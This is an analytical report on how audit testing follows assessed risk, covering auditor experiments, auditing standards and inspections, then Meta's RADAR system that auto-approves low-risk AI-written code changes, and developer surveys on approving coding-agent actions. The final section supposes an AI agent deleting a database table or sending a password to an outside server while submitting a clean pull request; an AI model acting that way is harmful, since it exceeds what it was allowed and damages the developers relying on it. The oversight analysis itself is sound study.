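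About a quarter of the participants could not correctly say afterwards whether their form had already contained last year's ratings. The main results held when the researchers excluded everyone who failed this check or a similar one about the guidance.

Participants in both experiments rated risks but didn't plan any tests. The results are good evidence about how ratings become outdated, but they can't explain why auditors who have raised a rating still repeat last year's tests.

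### Why auditors keep the old rating

Bonner and Majors propose three causes, all of which psychologists and economists have studied outside auditing. The first is that people take a default as advice. Bonner and Majors describe an experiment by McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein in which participants chose one of two summaries to read. More participants chose Summary B when it was the only one on the desk and they had to ask for Summary A than when both were on the desk. They were also more likely to say that the experimenter wanted them to read Summary B. A junior auditor might similarly assume that the firm is content with last year's rating, at least in doubtful cases. The auditing experiment may have encouraged this assumption, because the researchers told participants that their firm had chosen the type of form to balance effectiveness and efficiency.

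Regret may also matter. People tend to blame themselves more for a mistake they made by acting than for one they made by doing nothing, so an auditor may expect to regret a wrong rating less if they left it in place than if they introduced it. This resembles the fear that Mock, Wright and Srivastava described, because in both cases the auditor expects more trouble for departing from the usual file than for following it.

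Keeping the old rating also takes less effort, because the auditor needs only a few current facts consistent with it. To change a rating, the auditor has to compare the client's circumstances in both years, decide whether the difference matters, and choose between, say, a 4 and a 5. Doing this for nineteen ratings takes a lot of concentration.

To test these causes, Bonner and Majors examined which auditors the prefilled form affected most. Among auditors who did not receive the guidance and found it more acceptable to keep last year's rating when uncertain, the form reduced the number of correct ratings on changed risks by about 3.4. The reduction was 1.1 among those who found this less acceptable. It was also about 3.4 among auditors who cared less about accuracy, and 0.6 among those who cared more. One would expect these patterns if auditors treat the old rating as advice and want to save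 effort.

The evidence is only suggestive. The auditors described their attitudes after doing the task, and having just copied a page of ratings may well have led some of them to say that copying was acceptable. The key statistical tests were also borderline, with p-values of 0.088 and 0.049, even though they were one-sided, which halves the usual p-value.

The researchers found no support for regret as an explanation. They asked auditors how much they worried about wrongly changing a rating and about wrongly keeping one, but the answers grouped by whether the worry was about missing an error or wasting hours. The questions therefore didn't separate worry about changing a rating from worry about keeping one, and regret remains a possible but unproven explanation.

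### Guidance to weaken the default

According to Bonner and Majors, neither of two warnings in the 2018 study reduced the effect of the prefilled form. Some auditors read a reminder that relying on what they know from earlier audits isn't enough, along with a call for professional scepticism. Others read a similar reminder with an example from the task itself.

The 2025 guidance was more practical. It told auditors that their firm's leaders wanted them to focus on whether each risk had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and not to worry about the exact number. It explained that correctly raising a rating makes the audit more likely to catch errors, and correctly lowering one saves hours. This made it harder for auditors to believe that the firm wanted the old rating, and they no longer had to choose between a 4 and a 5.

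Among auditors with prefilled forms, those who read the guidance got 9.3 of the 14 changed risks right, and those who did not got 7.4. Bonner and Majors conclude that the guidance fully removed the harm from prefilling, but the data are less conclusive. Among auditors who read the guidance, those with blank forms still got about 0.85 more ratings right than those with prefilled forms, with a rough margin of error from 0.6 fewer to 2.3 more. The guidance may therefore have removed all of the original gap of 2.4 ratings, or hardly any of it.

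USC Marshall, the researchers' business school, separately published preliminary results that distinguish between risks that had risen and risks that had fallen. The extra benefit of the guidance for prefilled forms was statistically significant for risks that had fallen, but not for those that had risen. The researchers attributed the non-significant result to the size of the sample. They may be right, but the evidence is still weaker for rises in risk, which are more dangerous to miss than falls.

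The guidance also told auditors to aim for exactly what the researchers measured. A rating raised from 2 to 3 moves in the right direction even if the risk has really risen to 5, but a team that relied on it would add too few tests. Firms could use the same guidance and then ask a more experienced auditor to decide the numbers.

A 2024 article in the Journal of Accountancy suggests changing the default. Much audit software can roll forward all of last year's risk forms at once, with the expectation that the team will update them. According to the article, firms usually find this default hard to overcome despite good intentions. It recommends more limited options, such as carrying forward only the risks the team identified last year. Neither experiment tested this kind of partial carry-forward.

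### New evidence that leaves the plan unchanged

Glover, Jiambalvo and Kennedy (2000), in *Analytical Procedures and Audit-Planning Decisions*, studied a later stage, when the team has a preliminary plan and learns something unexpected. They gave 67 auditors an invented client whose figures had changed significantly and unexpectedly. The client's managers offered an explanation, and the auditors had either extensive or minimal independent evidence for it. In some versions of the case, the managers also had an explicit incentive to misstate the accounts.

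Auditing standards called for a revised plan when there was little evidence for the managers' explanation. According to the researchers' own account in Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 6* (2001), only 25% of the auditors revised their plans when managers had no explicit incentive to misstate. In the riskiest version of the case, where managers did have such an incentive, 56% planned more tests, but 44% did not.

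With about 17 auditors in each group, the true effect of the incentive could be anything from almost nothing to about 60 percentage points. A safer conclusion is that many auditors kept their plans when they should have reconsidered them. A prefilled risk form can't explain this, because the warning was in the case itself and the auditors didn't have to look for it.

The experiment comes closer to testing the second failure but does not isolate it. Some auditors may have believed the managers and so seen no increase in risk, which is a failure to update the assessment. Others may have recognised the increase and decided that their existing tests would deal with it. To separate the two, researchers would have to record each auditor's risk rating after the surprise and before the new plan.

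More testing is also not always the best response. In a simulation by Budescu, Peecher and Solomon (2012), more testing lowered the risk of missing a material misstatement only under certain conditions, and sometimes raised that risk. But an auditor who adds no tests still has to resolve the unexplained change.

Sometimes the risk assessment comes too late to affect the plan. The 2024 article in the Journal of Accountancy mentions surveys of accounting firms in which partners frequently approved the risk assessment forms well after the client's year end, when the team may already have done much of the work. But the Journal of Accountancy also reported that teams in the survey by Albring, Beasley and Watts had identified about nine in ten risks during initial planning, so late discovery is unlikely to explain why most of those teams kept their overall approach.

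### Hours, fees and the partner's wishes

Auditors do plan fewer hours than last year when asked to save time. Callahan Hill (2001), in *Planned audit hours*, gave auditors three cases, each with a request to be efficient. The first contained only that request. In the second, the trial balance (the list of the client's account balances) highlighted a material error from the previous year. In the third, there had been a material error in one area and none in the others. In all three, auditors planned significantly fewer hours than the previous audit had taken and suggested ways to save time.

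Callahan Hill concludes that the auditors did not use a "same as last year" strategy. This is true of their hours, but it does not show that their plans followed risk. A good plan for the third case would cut hours in the clean areas and keep them in the area with the error, but the total hours don't show where the auditors made cuts. They could also have cut hours by doing last year's tests in less time. Since every case included a request for efficiency, the experiment can't show what auditors would do without one.

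For the same reason, it matters where the team cuts testing when a client insists on a lower fee. Suppose the fee for accounts A and B in the worked example covers 70 items instead of 84. If the team cuts seven items from each account, audit risk rises to about 7% on both. If it cuts all 14 from account A, where most of the work is, audit risk on that account rises to almost 10%. The two plans cost the same, but only the first keeps testing in line with risk.

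An experiment has to vary both the fee and the risk to distinguish a general cut from a weaker response to risk. Houston (1999) did this in *The effects of fee pressure and client risk*, which examined how the two jointly affect the time budgets that audit seniors set. Bierstaker and Wright studied pressure from inside the firm, along with fee pressure, in 2001, and returned to it in *The Effect of Partner Preferences on the Development of Risk-Adjusted Program Plans* (2005). In the 2005 study, sixty-one auditors planned an audit program for a partner who preferred either efficiency or a balance between efficiency and effectiveness. These studies concern the step from risk to plan, so they are relevant to unused ratings. Gramling (1995) proposed that such pressures could also act earlier, by influencing what information auditors look for and how they evaluate it. If so, a partner's wish for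 a quick audit could also produce stale ratings.

An experiment by Houston, Peters and Pratt (2005) may also help explain Johnstone and Bedard's finding that riskier clients paid higher fees without getting more audit hours. It gave partners and managers one of four events that made an audit riskier and asked them for a new plan. When the event was the discovery of an error, the extra work they planned accounted for the whole increase in the fee. When it was an inconsistency with accounting rules, the remaining risk of a lawsuit accounted for more of the increase than the extra work did. In that second case the firm has noticed the risk and is charging for it, but a researcher who looks only at the tests will see a weaker response.

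### The case for keeping last year's plan

Last year's plan contains knowledge from earlier audits. It may show which warehouse keeps the original delivery notes, which customers never answer confirmation letters, and which tests produced useful evidence. A new team that plans from scratch can lose this knowledge or spend much of the audit recovering it.

In the experiment by Bonner and Majors, auditors with prefilled forms did better on the risks that had not changed. They rated 91% of these correctly, compared with 63% for auditors with blank forms. Preliminary results from USC Marshall suggest that the auditors with blank forms changed ratings too often. The experiment favoured the blank form because 14 of the 19 risks had changed. At the accuracy rates in the table, the blank form produces more correct ratings overall only if more than about 62% of a client's risks have changed. In the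 Japanese files, by contrast, at least six clients in ten probably kept the same inherent risk ratings from one year to the next.

For a client with 20 risks, four of which have changed, auditors would correctly rate about 2.8 of the changed risks on a blank form, compared with 2.1 on a prefilled one. But with the blank form they would also wrongly alter about 4.6 more of the 16 unchanged risks. This estimate assumes that accuracy stays the same when fewer risks have changed, and nobody knows whether it does. It also counts a rating of 4 instead of 3 as a full mistake, and treats all mistakes as equally serious. One missed rise in risk could do more harm than several needless increases in a rating, so the blank form may still be the better choice for a client whose business is changing quickly.

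A fixed minimum of testing also protects against wrong ratings. If the team mistakenly gives account A the same ratings as account B, it will test only 28 items and run an audit risk of about 20%. If the firm requires at least 42 items on every account of this size, the same mistake leaves an audit risk of about 10%. However, the team then tests 14 extra items on each account that is as safe as account B. Whether the extra testing is worthwhile depends on how often the ratings are wrong, and Waller's data suggest that many of them are only weakly related to where the errors are.

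These arguments support using last year's plan as a starting point and a minimum, but not as a maximum, because a minimum of 42 items still lets the team test 56 when the risk has risen. A minimum also doesn't help if the tests don't suit a new risk, such as customers who can no longer pay.

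## Standards and inspections meant to tie testing to risk

Since 2006, rule-makers have required auditors to record which test responds to which risk, and inspectors have checked whether the tests are adequate. Both measures could improve audits, but auditors can document the link between risk and testing better without changing how much they test.

### What auditors now have to do

The standards covering most of this period come from three bodies. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's own body, sets the rules for audits of private American companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets them for audits of listed ones. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the standards that many other countries use.

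| Standard | First audits affected | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| AICPA, SAS 104 to 111 (2006) | Periods beginning on or after 15 December 2006 | Have a basis for every risk rating, including a maximum one; document the link between assessed risks and tests |
| PCAOB, Auditing Standards 8 to 15 (2010) | Periods beginning on or after 15 December 2010 | Summarise the risks and link the responses to them; perform detailed tests that specifically address each significant risk |
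| IAASB, ISA 315 (Revised 2019) | Periods beginning on or after 15 December 2021 | Rate inherent risk separately from control risk, on a continuous spectrum; look again at large accounts with no identified risk |
| AICPA, SAS 145 (2021) | Periods ending on or after 15 December 2023 | Largely the same as ISA 315 (Revised 2019) |

Under the rule on maximum ratings, auditors could no longer set a risk at the maximum to avoid assessing it. The later requirement to rate inherent risk and control risk separately is consistent with Blay and colleagues' finding that auditors respond to inherent risk with better evidence and to control risk with more work.

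ISA 315 covers how auditors assess risks. Its companion, the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 330 The Auditor's Responses to Assessed Risks*, requires auditors to obtain more persuasive evidence where the assessed risk is higher, and to document how their tests link to the risks of particular assertions.

Suppose a client's largest customer is close to bankruptcy. The audit team rates the valuation of receivables as high risk and links that risk to a check of what the customer has paid since the year end and a review of the customer's own accounts. Anyone reading the file can see why the team chose those tests. If the team instead linked the risk to customer confirmations, the file would still show a link, but the test would not address the risk.

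A documented link also doesn't show that the team tested enough. Under guidance in ISA 330, the extent of testing generally increases with risk, but the standard sets no amounts. If the controls over account B failed, a team could record the higher risk, link it to a test of the same 28 items when 42 are now needed, and have a file that looks complete. The team would have met the documentation requirement but not the requirement for more persuasive evidence.

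SAS 145 has a more direct effect on sample sizes. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, explains that control risk stays at the maximum under this standard if the team does not test the controls. For account B, the team must then test 42 items even if it believes the controls are fairly good. It can test 28 instead only if it tests the controls and finds that they work. A team that never tests controls will have maximum control risk on every account, so any difference in testing has to come from its inherent risk ratings. If those are also flat, as they were in Waller's files, the new standard will produce uniform testing.

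ISA 330 also lets an auditor who relies on an unchanged control use evidence from an earlier audit, as long as they test the control again at least once in every three audits. But the auditor must test controls over significant risks every year. Because of this rotation, a researcher comparing two years of files could see control tests appear or disappear without any change in risk.

### The proposed changes to ISA 330

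The IAASB is revising ISA 330, the international standard on responding to risk. The board unanimously approved a draft in June 2026 (IAASB, *Latest On Our Projects*, 2026). It published the draft on 5 August, with others on audit evidence and analytical procedures, and will take comments until 15 December (IAASB, 2026). It aims to complete the final standards in late 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026).

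*IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, describes the draft. The new rules would apply to periods beginning at least about 18 months after the IAASB approves them. If the IAASB keeps to its schedule, a company whose financial year begins in January would probably first be audited under them for 2030.

ISA 330 currently requires some substantive testing of every material account, however low the risk. The IAASB's most important proposal for linking testing to risk is to drop this requirement and rely more on the risk assessment under ISA 315. The AUASB adds that an auditor could respond to some risks with tests of controls alone, provided the inherent risk is not towards the high end and the controls reduce the overall risk to an acceptably low level.

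A third account, C, has an inherent risk of 0.2 and a control risk of 0.25. Their product is a 5% chance of a material error, which already meets the target in the worked example, so the audit risk model requires no substantive tests. Under the current standard the team must do some anyway, but under the proposal it might only have to test the controls.

This would let test plans follow assessed risk more closely, mainly by allowing less work on low-risk accounts. But a wrong rating would do more harm. If the controls over account C do not work, an audit with no substantive tests has a 20% chance of leaving a material error in place. Testing 14 items would reduce that to about 10%.

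The board proposes requiring auditors to step back and evaluate whether the evidence from their tests is sufficient and appropriate for the assessed risks. This could catch risk ratings that nobody acted on, but probably not ratings that are out of date.

The IAASB is also revising its standard on confirmations. It discussed a first full draft in September 2026 and plans to open a consultation in February 2027.

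### What inspectors found

The PCAOB has published figures for how often auditors fell short of its 2010 standards. The Center for Audit Quality's *Public Policy Monitor* (2015) summarises them:

| Inspection year | Audits inspected where the standards applied | Audits with a serious deficiency under them |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 632 | 26% (about 164) |
| 2013 | 848 | 27% (about 229) |

A deficiency counted as serious if it contributed significantly to auditors issuing an opinion without enough support. Preliminary data for 2014 also showed a high rate, so the problem lasted beyond the first year or two under the new rules.

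These figures cover all eight standards, so they don't measure the share of audits in which testing failed to follow risk, but some of the deficiencies were of that kind. The Center for Audit Quality lists firms that identified fraud risks or other significant risks but did not perform tests that specifically addressed them. Other firms relied on controls without testing them enough, or failed to consider evidence that contradicted the accounts. Sherry (2015), in *PCAOB Warns of Risk-Assessment Audit Deficiencies*, reports that the standard on responding to risks was among the three that auditors breached most often.

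Deloitte's *PCAOB Staff Inspection Brief Details Objectives and Scope of 2015 Inspections* reports that inspectors choose audits largely by risk, not at random, and concentrate on areas that are difficult or have recurring deficiencies. Suppose one audit in ten is risky, and that 40% of the risky audits and 10% of the others have a serious deficiency. The overall rate is 13%, but if inspectors draw half their sample from the risky audits, they will find serious deficiencies in 25% of it. The PCAOB's rates may therefore be well above the rate for all audits of listed companies. The one-point rise between 2012 and 2013 also doesn't show whether audits got worse, because the mix of inspected audits may have changed.

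The AICPA's evidence comes from peer review, in which accountants from one firm examine another firm's work. *Risk assessment merits increased auditor focus*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports that the 2016 reviews suggested more than 10% of auditors were falling short of the risk assessment standards. That share is approximate and covers every kind of failure to meet the standards, not only missing links between risks and tests. It cannot be compared with the PCAOB's 26%, because the two programmes review different clients and use different criteria.

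The PCAOB suggests some possible causes of the deficiencies that better documentation would not fix. Sherry lists a poor understanding of the client, tools that were not designed to tailor risk assessment, and weak supervision. Firms responded with new training, guidance and tools, and in some cases extra required procedures. Adding the same compulsory test to every audit increases testing without tying it more closely to risk.

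### Hours that follow the inspector

Inspections also give auditors a reason to work harder on whatever the inspector is likely to read. Detzen, Gold and Wright (2024) tested this in *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* with 182 experienced auditors, who planned the hours for several accounts. The researchers varied whether one account had a low or a high chance of inspection.

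According to the American Accounting Association's summary of the paper, auditors planned about seven more hours for trade receivables when the chance of inspection was high, although the risk of misstatement in that account was the same. They planned fewer hours for accounts that were less likely to be inspected, even when those accounts had a high risk of misstatement.

Suppose the team in the worked example expects an inspector to look at account B, the safe one, and moves seven hours of testing there from account A. If each item takes half an hour to test, that is enough time for 14 items. The move turns the risk-adjusted plan into the even split and almost doubles audit risk on account A. A researcher who later examined the file would see identical samples for two accounts with different risks, and might conclude that the team had ignored risk.

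The researchers set inspection risk and misstatement risk separately in the experiment, so a higher risk of misstatement can't explain the extra hours on receivables. On real audits the two risks often go together, because inspectors look for risky areas. An auditor preparing for inspection may therefore test the right account, though not because of its misstatement risk. Preparing for inspection does harm when the two risks diverge, for example at a client whose receivables are simple but whose inventory is in disorder.

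The experiment does not show how often this happens. The auditors planned an invented audit and had information about how likely an inspection was, whereas a real team has to guess. Seven hours would also be a much larger shift on a 40-hour account than on a 400-hour one.

Inspections can tie auditors' effort more closely to risk when riskier clients are more likely to be inspected. In *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*, Bhaskar (2019) tested this by having each participant make decisions about a higher-risk and a lower-risk client. Inspections led participants to put more effort into the higher-risk client, but also made them more anxious, and their decisions about the lower-risk client got worse. Such inspections shift effort to where inspectors are likely to look, so effort follows risk only as well as the inspectors' choices do.

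The effect may also be temporary. Accounting firms inspect some of their own audits, and *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* (2023) reports that teams returned to their earlier level of effort after a favourable rating. The response to unfavourable ratings was more encouraging. Given evidence of a problem, teams worked harder on later audits of the same client, and the extra work improved the client's financial reporting, provided that the PCAOB had not found the firm's inspection programme deficient.

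The American Accounting Association suggests that regulators consider more random inspections, so that auditors have less reason to guess what an inspector will choose. Random selection would also produce deficiency rates that apply to audits in general. But inspectors would spend more of their time on safe audits and might miss some of the worst ones. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing only some inspections at random.

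### Did written guidance change the amount of testing?

There is little evidence from real audits that written guidance alone tied testing to risk. Inspections and peer reviews check whether auditors met a standard, but they do not compare hours or sample sizes before and after it took effect. If they find fewer missing links between risks and tests, teams may have begun to choose tests to suit the risks, or they may have added a column to a form and filled it in with last year's tests.

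The Finnish study by Niemi and colleagues comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, but its estimate was imprecise, and much else changed over the 14 years it covers. Johnstone and Bedard found that auditors' response to earnings manipulation was growing before any of the standards in the table existed, so auditors can become more responsive for reasons other than these standards.

Instructions had some effect in two experiments, but Zimbelman measured planned hours on an invented case, and Bonner and Majors measured only risk ratings.

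Researchers could get better evidence by using the different dates on which American standards changed. From 2007 to 2010, audits of private companies followed the new AICPA rules, while audits of public companies still followed the PCAOB's older ones. A researcher with files from both groups could check whether testing began to follow risk more closely at private companies first. The comparison would be imperfect because the PCAOB also changed its rules on auditing internal controls in 2007. But the researcher could measure hours and samples directly instead of counting documented links.

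## Risk-scored code review at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, uses software to score the risk of each proposed change to part of its code and to decide whether a person has to review it. This builds the link between risk and review into the company's tools, whereas under an auditing standard, the audit team has to match its tests to its risk ratings itself.

At Meta, a diff is a code change submitted for review before it is merged, which most developers call a pull request. According to Meta (2022), every diff had to be reviewed. Since then, AI agents have made changes much faster to produce. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that diffs per developer rose by 51% in a year, and they attribute more than 80% of that growth to AI agents. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta therefore introduced RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto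 Review), which approves some low-risk changes automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers.

### How RADAR routes a change

RADAR first sorts changes by author. Some come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit in many places and can follow fixed rules or use a language model. Other changes come from RACER, Meta's AI agent for routine jobs such as deleting unused code. RACER follows runbooks, which are preset instructions for one type of task. Engineers write the rest, often with some help from AI.

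| Author of the change | Usual score threshold | Human review if the change passes every check |
|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | None | None |
| Codemod with a language model | Safest 20% | None |
| RACER | Safest 50% for runbooks on an approved list, 20% for others | None |
| Engineer | Safest 5% | After merging, or none if the change meets stricter criteria |

Engineers approve a fixed-rule codemod once, and its individual changes then skip the risk score. All other changes go through several checks. RADAR excludes open-source code and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Engineers must have a suitable role and belong to a team's on-call rota. Over the past 60 days, a runbook must have had no production incidents (faults serious enough to affect users) and few changes rejected or later undone.

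The next check is the Diff Risk Score, which ranks changes by how likely they are to cause a production incident. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version, a language model trained on past changes and Meta's records of which ones had caused incidents. Its input is the change's title, code and test plan. RADAR uses only the ranking, so a 20% threshold admits the fifth of changes with the lowest scores.

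A second language model then reads the change and looks for known safe and risky features. Adding comments or deleting unused code counts as safe, while a possible bug or security hole disqualifies the change. The model must rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher, and the change must pass automated tests. After approval, changes from RACER and the AI codemods wait for a set time in which a person can still reject them.

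Each organisation at Meta can set its own thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for automated changes so much that the score effectively screens nothing out, which leaves the decision to the second model. The same change could therefore need a human reviewer in one organisation but not another.

Companies can also use simpler rules to decide which changes get extra review. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that Amazon responded to a series of outages by requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. In IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* (2026), Amazon disputed AI's role in the outages, saying that only one outage was related to AI and that none involved AI-generated code.

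### Whether higher scores mean more incidents

A threshold is useful only if changes with higher scores cause more incidents. Adams and colleagues do not report incident rates by score. They give only an example of the score's intended performance, in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. In that example, a flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one.

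Abreu and colleagues tested the score on 181,052 diffs from one Meta organisation between July and October 2023. Those diffs caused 305 incidents. The table shows incident rates calculated from the results for their best model.

| Position in the risk ranking | Diffs (approximate) | Incidents | Incidents per 1,000 diffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 9,100 | 80 | 8.8 |
| Next 5% | 9,100 | 49 | 5.4 |
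| Next 40% | 72,400 | 141 | 1.9 |
| Safest 50% | 90,500 | 35 | 0.4 |

The riskiest changes caused incidents at about 23 times the rate of the safest half. This is a much stronger relationship than Waller found between auditors' risk ratings and the errors in their clients' accounts. But over 99% of the riskiest changes caused no incident, and the safest half caused 35 incidents in three months.

Risk scoring also did better than Meta's own experts. Meta used to ask experts which folders were too risky to change during code freezes, which are periods such as holidays when it restricts changes. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) found that the experts' choices would have flagged 27% of changes and caught 38% of incidents. A simpler statistical model that flagged the same number of changes would have caught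 61%. But the experts had a harder task, because they had to choose whole folders in advance rather than judge individual changes.

Amazon's Prime Video has built a similar model for deciding which changes are safe to release during live events. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that the model missed about a fifth of the risky changes in data from 2024 and had yet to be tried during live events.

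There are two reasons to be careful about applying the Meta results to RADAR. First, the results predate the recent growth in AI-written changes, and a model that learned from people's mistakes may be worse at spotting an AI agent's. Second, the incident records come from a time when every change had a human review, so the score predicts which errors will both occur and get past a reviewer. This makes it closer to audit risk than to inherent risk.

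Suppose 10 in 1,000 changes of a certain type contain a serious error, and reviewers catch nine of the ten. Meta then records one incident per 1,000 changes, so the model ranks this type as fairly safe. If Meta stops reviewing these changes because of their low scores, the incident rate could rise tenfold. RADAR's other checks may catch some of these errors, but the score doesn't account for them.

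### RADAR's results

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. Engineers undid its changes at one-third the rate of changes outside RADAR, and its changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

RADAR handles changes that Meta selected as safe, so these figures don't show that it reviews code better than people. In the 2023 data, the safest half of changes caused incidents at about one-eighth the rate of the riskier half, although all of them had the same kind of review. RADAR's other filters select even more strongly for safety, so much of the gap would probably exist whoever reviewed the changes. Meta could separate the effect of selection from the effect of the reviewer by randomly sending some of the changes that RADAR would approve to human reviewers and comparing the results.

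A footnote provides more direct evidence. Experts at Meta examined each incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, although the wording is unclear. This supports Meta's decision to skip human review for these changes, but the experts were judging their own company's system with hindsight and looked only at incidents.

The rates may also make RADAR look safer than it is because they are based on all the changes it reviewed, including the 38% it did not merge. If only merged changes caused incidents, and the comparison group contains only merged changes, RADAR's incident rate would be about 1/31 of the rate outside RADAR, and its revert rate would be just over half the rate outside RADAR.

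Some errors may not have surfaced yet. RADAR reached 25,000 reviews a day, and at that rate 535,000 changes would take about three weeks. Since Meta expanded the system gradually, many of the changes may have been recent when the researchers counted the incidents. A fault in rarely used code could take months to appear. Adams and colleagues also acknowledge that engineers may fix some faults without recording an incident.

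Meta at one point relaxed the threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say that this allowed more automatic approvals without making the code less safe. RADAR approved 60% of eligible diffs under the new threshold, but Adams and colleagues do not give the earlier rate. Their figures for incidents and reverts cover the whole period, so readers cannot compare safety under the two thresholds.

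The time savings are also hard to interpret. The researchers report that RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a diff to closing it by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, in which case RADAR's median time was about 77% shorter. They also report a 35% reduction in the median time that diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review. Both comparisons are between different kinds of changes, and simple changes would probably get through human review faster too.

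All of the researchers work for Meta, and the company has not released the underlying data. The results also combine changes written by AI, engineers and fixed-rule programs, so they do not show how safe the AI-written changes were.

### Where people can still override the score

An audit team can raise a client's risk rating and still repeat last year's tests. RADAR prevents this by automatically sending any change that misses the threshold to a human reviewer. Each change also gets a new score, so nobody can reuse an old one.

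But people still decide where to set the thresholds and which runbooks to approve. A runbook qualifies partly through its clean record, which raises the same problem as auditors' habit of testing less after a year without errors. In the 2023 data, the average change had a 0.17% chance of causing an incident. At that rate, a runbook no safer than average would have about a 43% chance of producing 500 changes without an incident. A clean record would have to cover about 1,800 changes to be good evidence that a runbook was safer than average. Meta requires a minimum number of changes, but Adams and colleagues do not give the number. A low rate of human rejections is also weaker evidence that a runbook is safe once its changes can skip human review.

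In Meta's winter code freeze of 2023, the risk model flagged 16% of changes. Engineers could override the model by giving a reason, and they merged more than a third of the flagged changes this way. Some overrides are probably sensible, because an engineer may know something that the score doesn't reflect. Compared with the previous winter, Meta merged 42% more changes and had 52% fewer incidents, so incidents per change fell by about two-thirds. Mockus and colleagues credit the model, but a comparison of two winters cannot rule out other causes.

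### Human effort on the riskier changes

Adams and colleagues argue that RADAR helps shift reviewers' attention towards riskier changes, but they do not measure whether it does. Reviewers could use the time they save to review risky code carefully, but they could also use it to write more code or get through the queue faster.

A single threshold also creates only two levels of scrutiny. If it were set at the middle of the risk ranking, the company would automate review of the safer half of changes and send the riskier half to human reviewers, who might give each change about the same attention. Yet in the 2023 data, the riskiest 5% of changes caused incidents at about 4.5 times the rate of changes in the riskier half but outside the riskiest 10%.

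Meta has separately tried to increase scrutiny of its riskiest changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a five-week randomised trial on 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5%. Half went through the usual process. For the other half, the system assigned an extra reviewer and warned a diff's author if they tried to merge without approval from that reviewer or another recommended expert. The author could override the warning by giving a reason.

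| Outcome | Change compared with the usual process |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' comments | +6.2% |
| Reviewers' active time | +1.0% |
| Diffs that authors abandoned | +13.1% |
| Diffs whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Rejections by reviewers | No significant change |

The extra reviewer led to more discussion but only 1% more reading time, which is about 12 seconds on a 20-minute review. If this measure adds up the time of everyone who reviewed a diff, either the extra reviewers spent very little time on it or the others spent less.

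The lower final scores are encouraging but do not prove the code became safer. An author may have fixed a real problem or found wording or code that the model scores as less risky, as an auditor might lower a rating to justify a smaller test. Authors may have abandoned more changes because they recognised the danger or because the process was a nuisance. The researchers did not measure whether the extra scrutiny prevented incidents.

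Choosing the extra reviewer more carefully may matter more than adding one. In a second trial on 5,372 high-risk diffs, Paraspatki and colleagues compared the existing method of choosing reviewers with a new one that gave more weight to recent, relevant experience. The new method raised reviewers' active time by about 11%, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.04) and the number of comments did not change significantly.

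Some evidence suggests that Meta's engineers also gave riskier changes more attention without a rule requiring it. Mockus and colleagues found that changes with more reviewers were more likely to cause incidents. They suggest that experienced engineers sense which changes are dangerous and arrange more checks, but that the checks don't remove all the extra risk. Large changes that affect several teams may also need more reviewers because no one person knows all the code.

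## How developers check the work of AI agents

Meta's RADAR decides which code changes a person has to look at. Developers without such a system decide for themselves what to check. In code review, they read the code an agent has written, often as a pull request. In action approval, they allow or refuse a single step the agent proposes, such as running a command or reading a file. An agent may delete a database table or send a password to an outside server and still submit a faultless pull request, so code review alone can miss damage done by the agent's actions.

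### Three patterns of checking

A developer can closely examine everything an agent does, approve everything after a glance, or look closely only where harm is more likely. The first two approaches apply the same level of checking to everything, whatever the risk.

In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions in a month. Of these, 100 are risky, such as commands that delete data, and each has a 5% chance of doing harm. The other 900 are routine, with a 0.1% chance each. About six of the 1,000 actions would be harmful. The example also assumes that a close check always catches a harmful action and a quick approval never does.

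| Pattern | Close checks | Harmful actions missed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly heavy | 1,000 | 0 |
| Uniformly light | 0 | 5.9 |
| Close check of a random half | 500 | 3.0 |
| Close check of risky actions only | 100 | 0.9 |
| The same, but a fifth of the risky actions carry a "routine" label | 80 | 1.9 |

If each close check takes a minute, checking every action closely takes almost 17 hours, while checking only the risky ones takes less than two. Mislabelling a fifth of the risky actions doubles the number of harmful actions that get through, but the developer still misses fewer than by checking a random half of all the actions.

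A developer may also mix the patterns, for example by reading every line of an agent's code but approving all of its actions at a glance.

### How developers approve actions

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Their answers suggest that many developers try to match their safeguards to the risk. 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, 53% restricted what the agent could access, and 50% required extra human review for high-risk changes. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

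Wu and colleagues asked respondents how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one type. Since 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, at least a quarter of the sample must have done both. The two practices can be consistent, because a developer might examine every deletion but approve every web search without close review.

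The share of respondents who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. This difference is in the right direction, but it should be larger if approval closely followed the stakes. Internet access is also risky, since an agent can use it to send data out.

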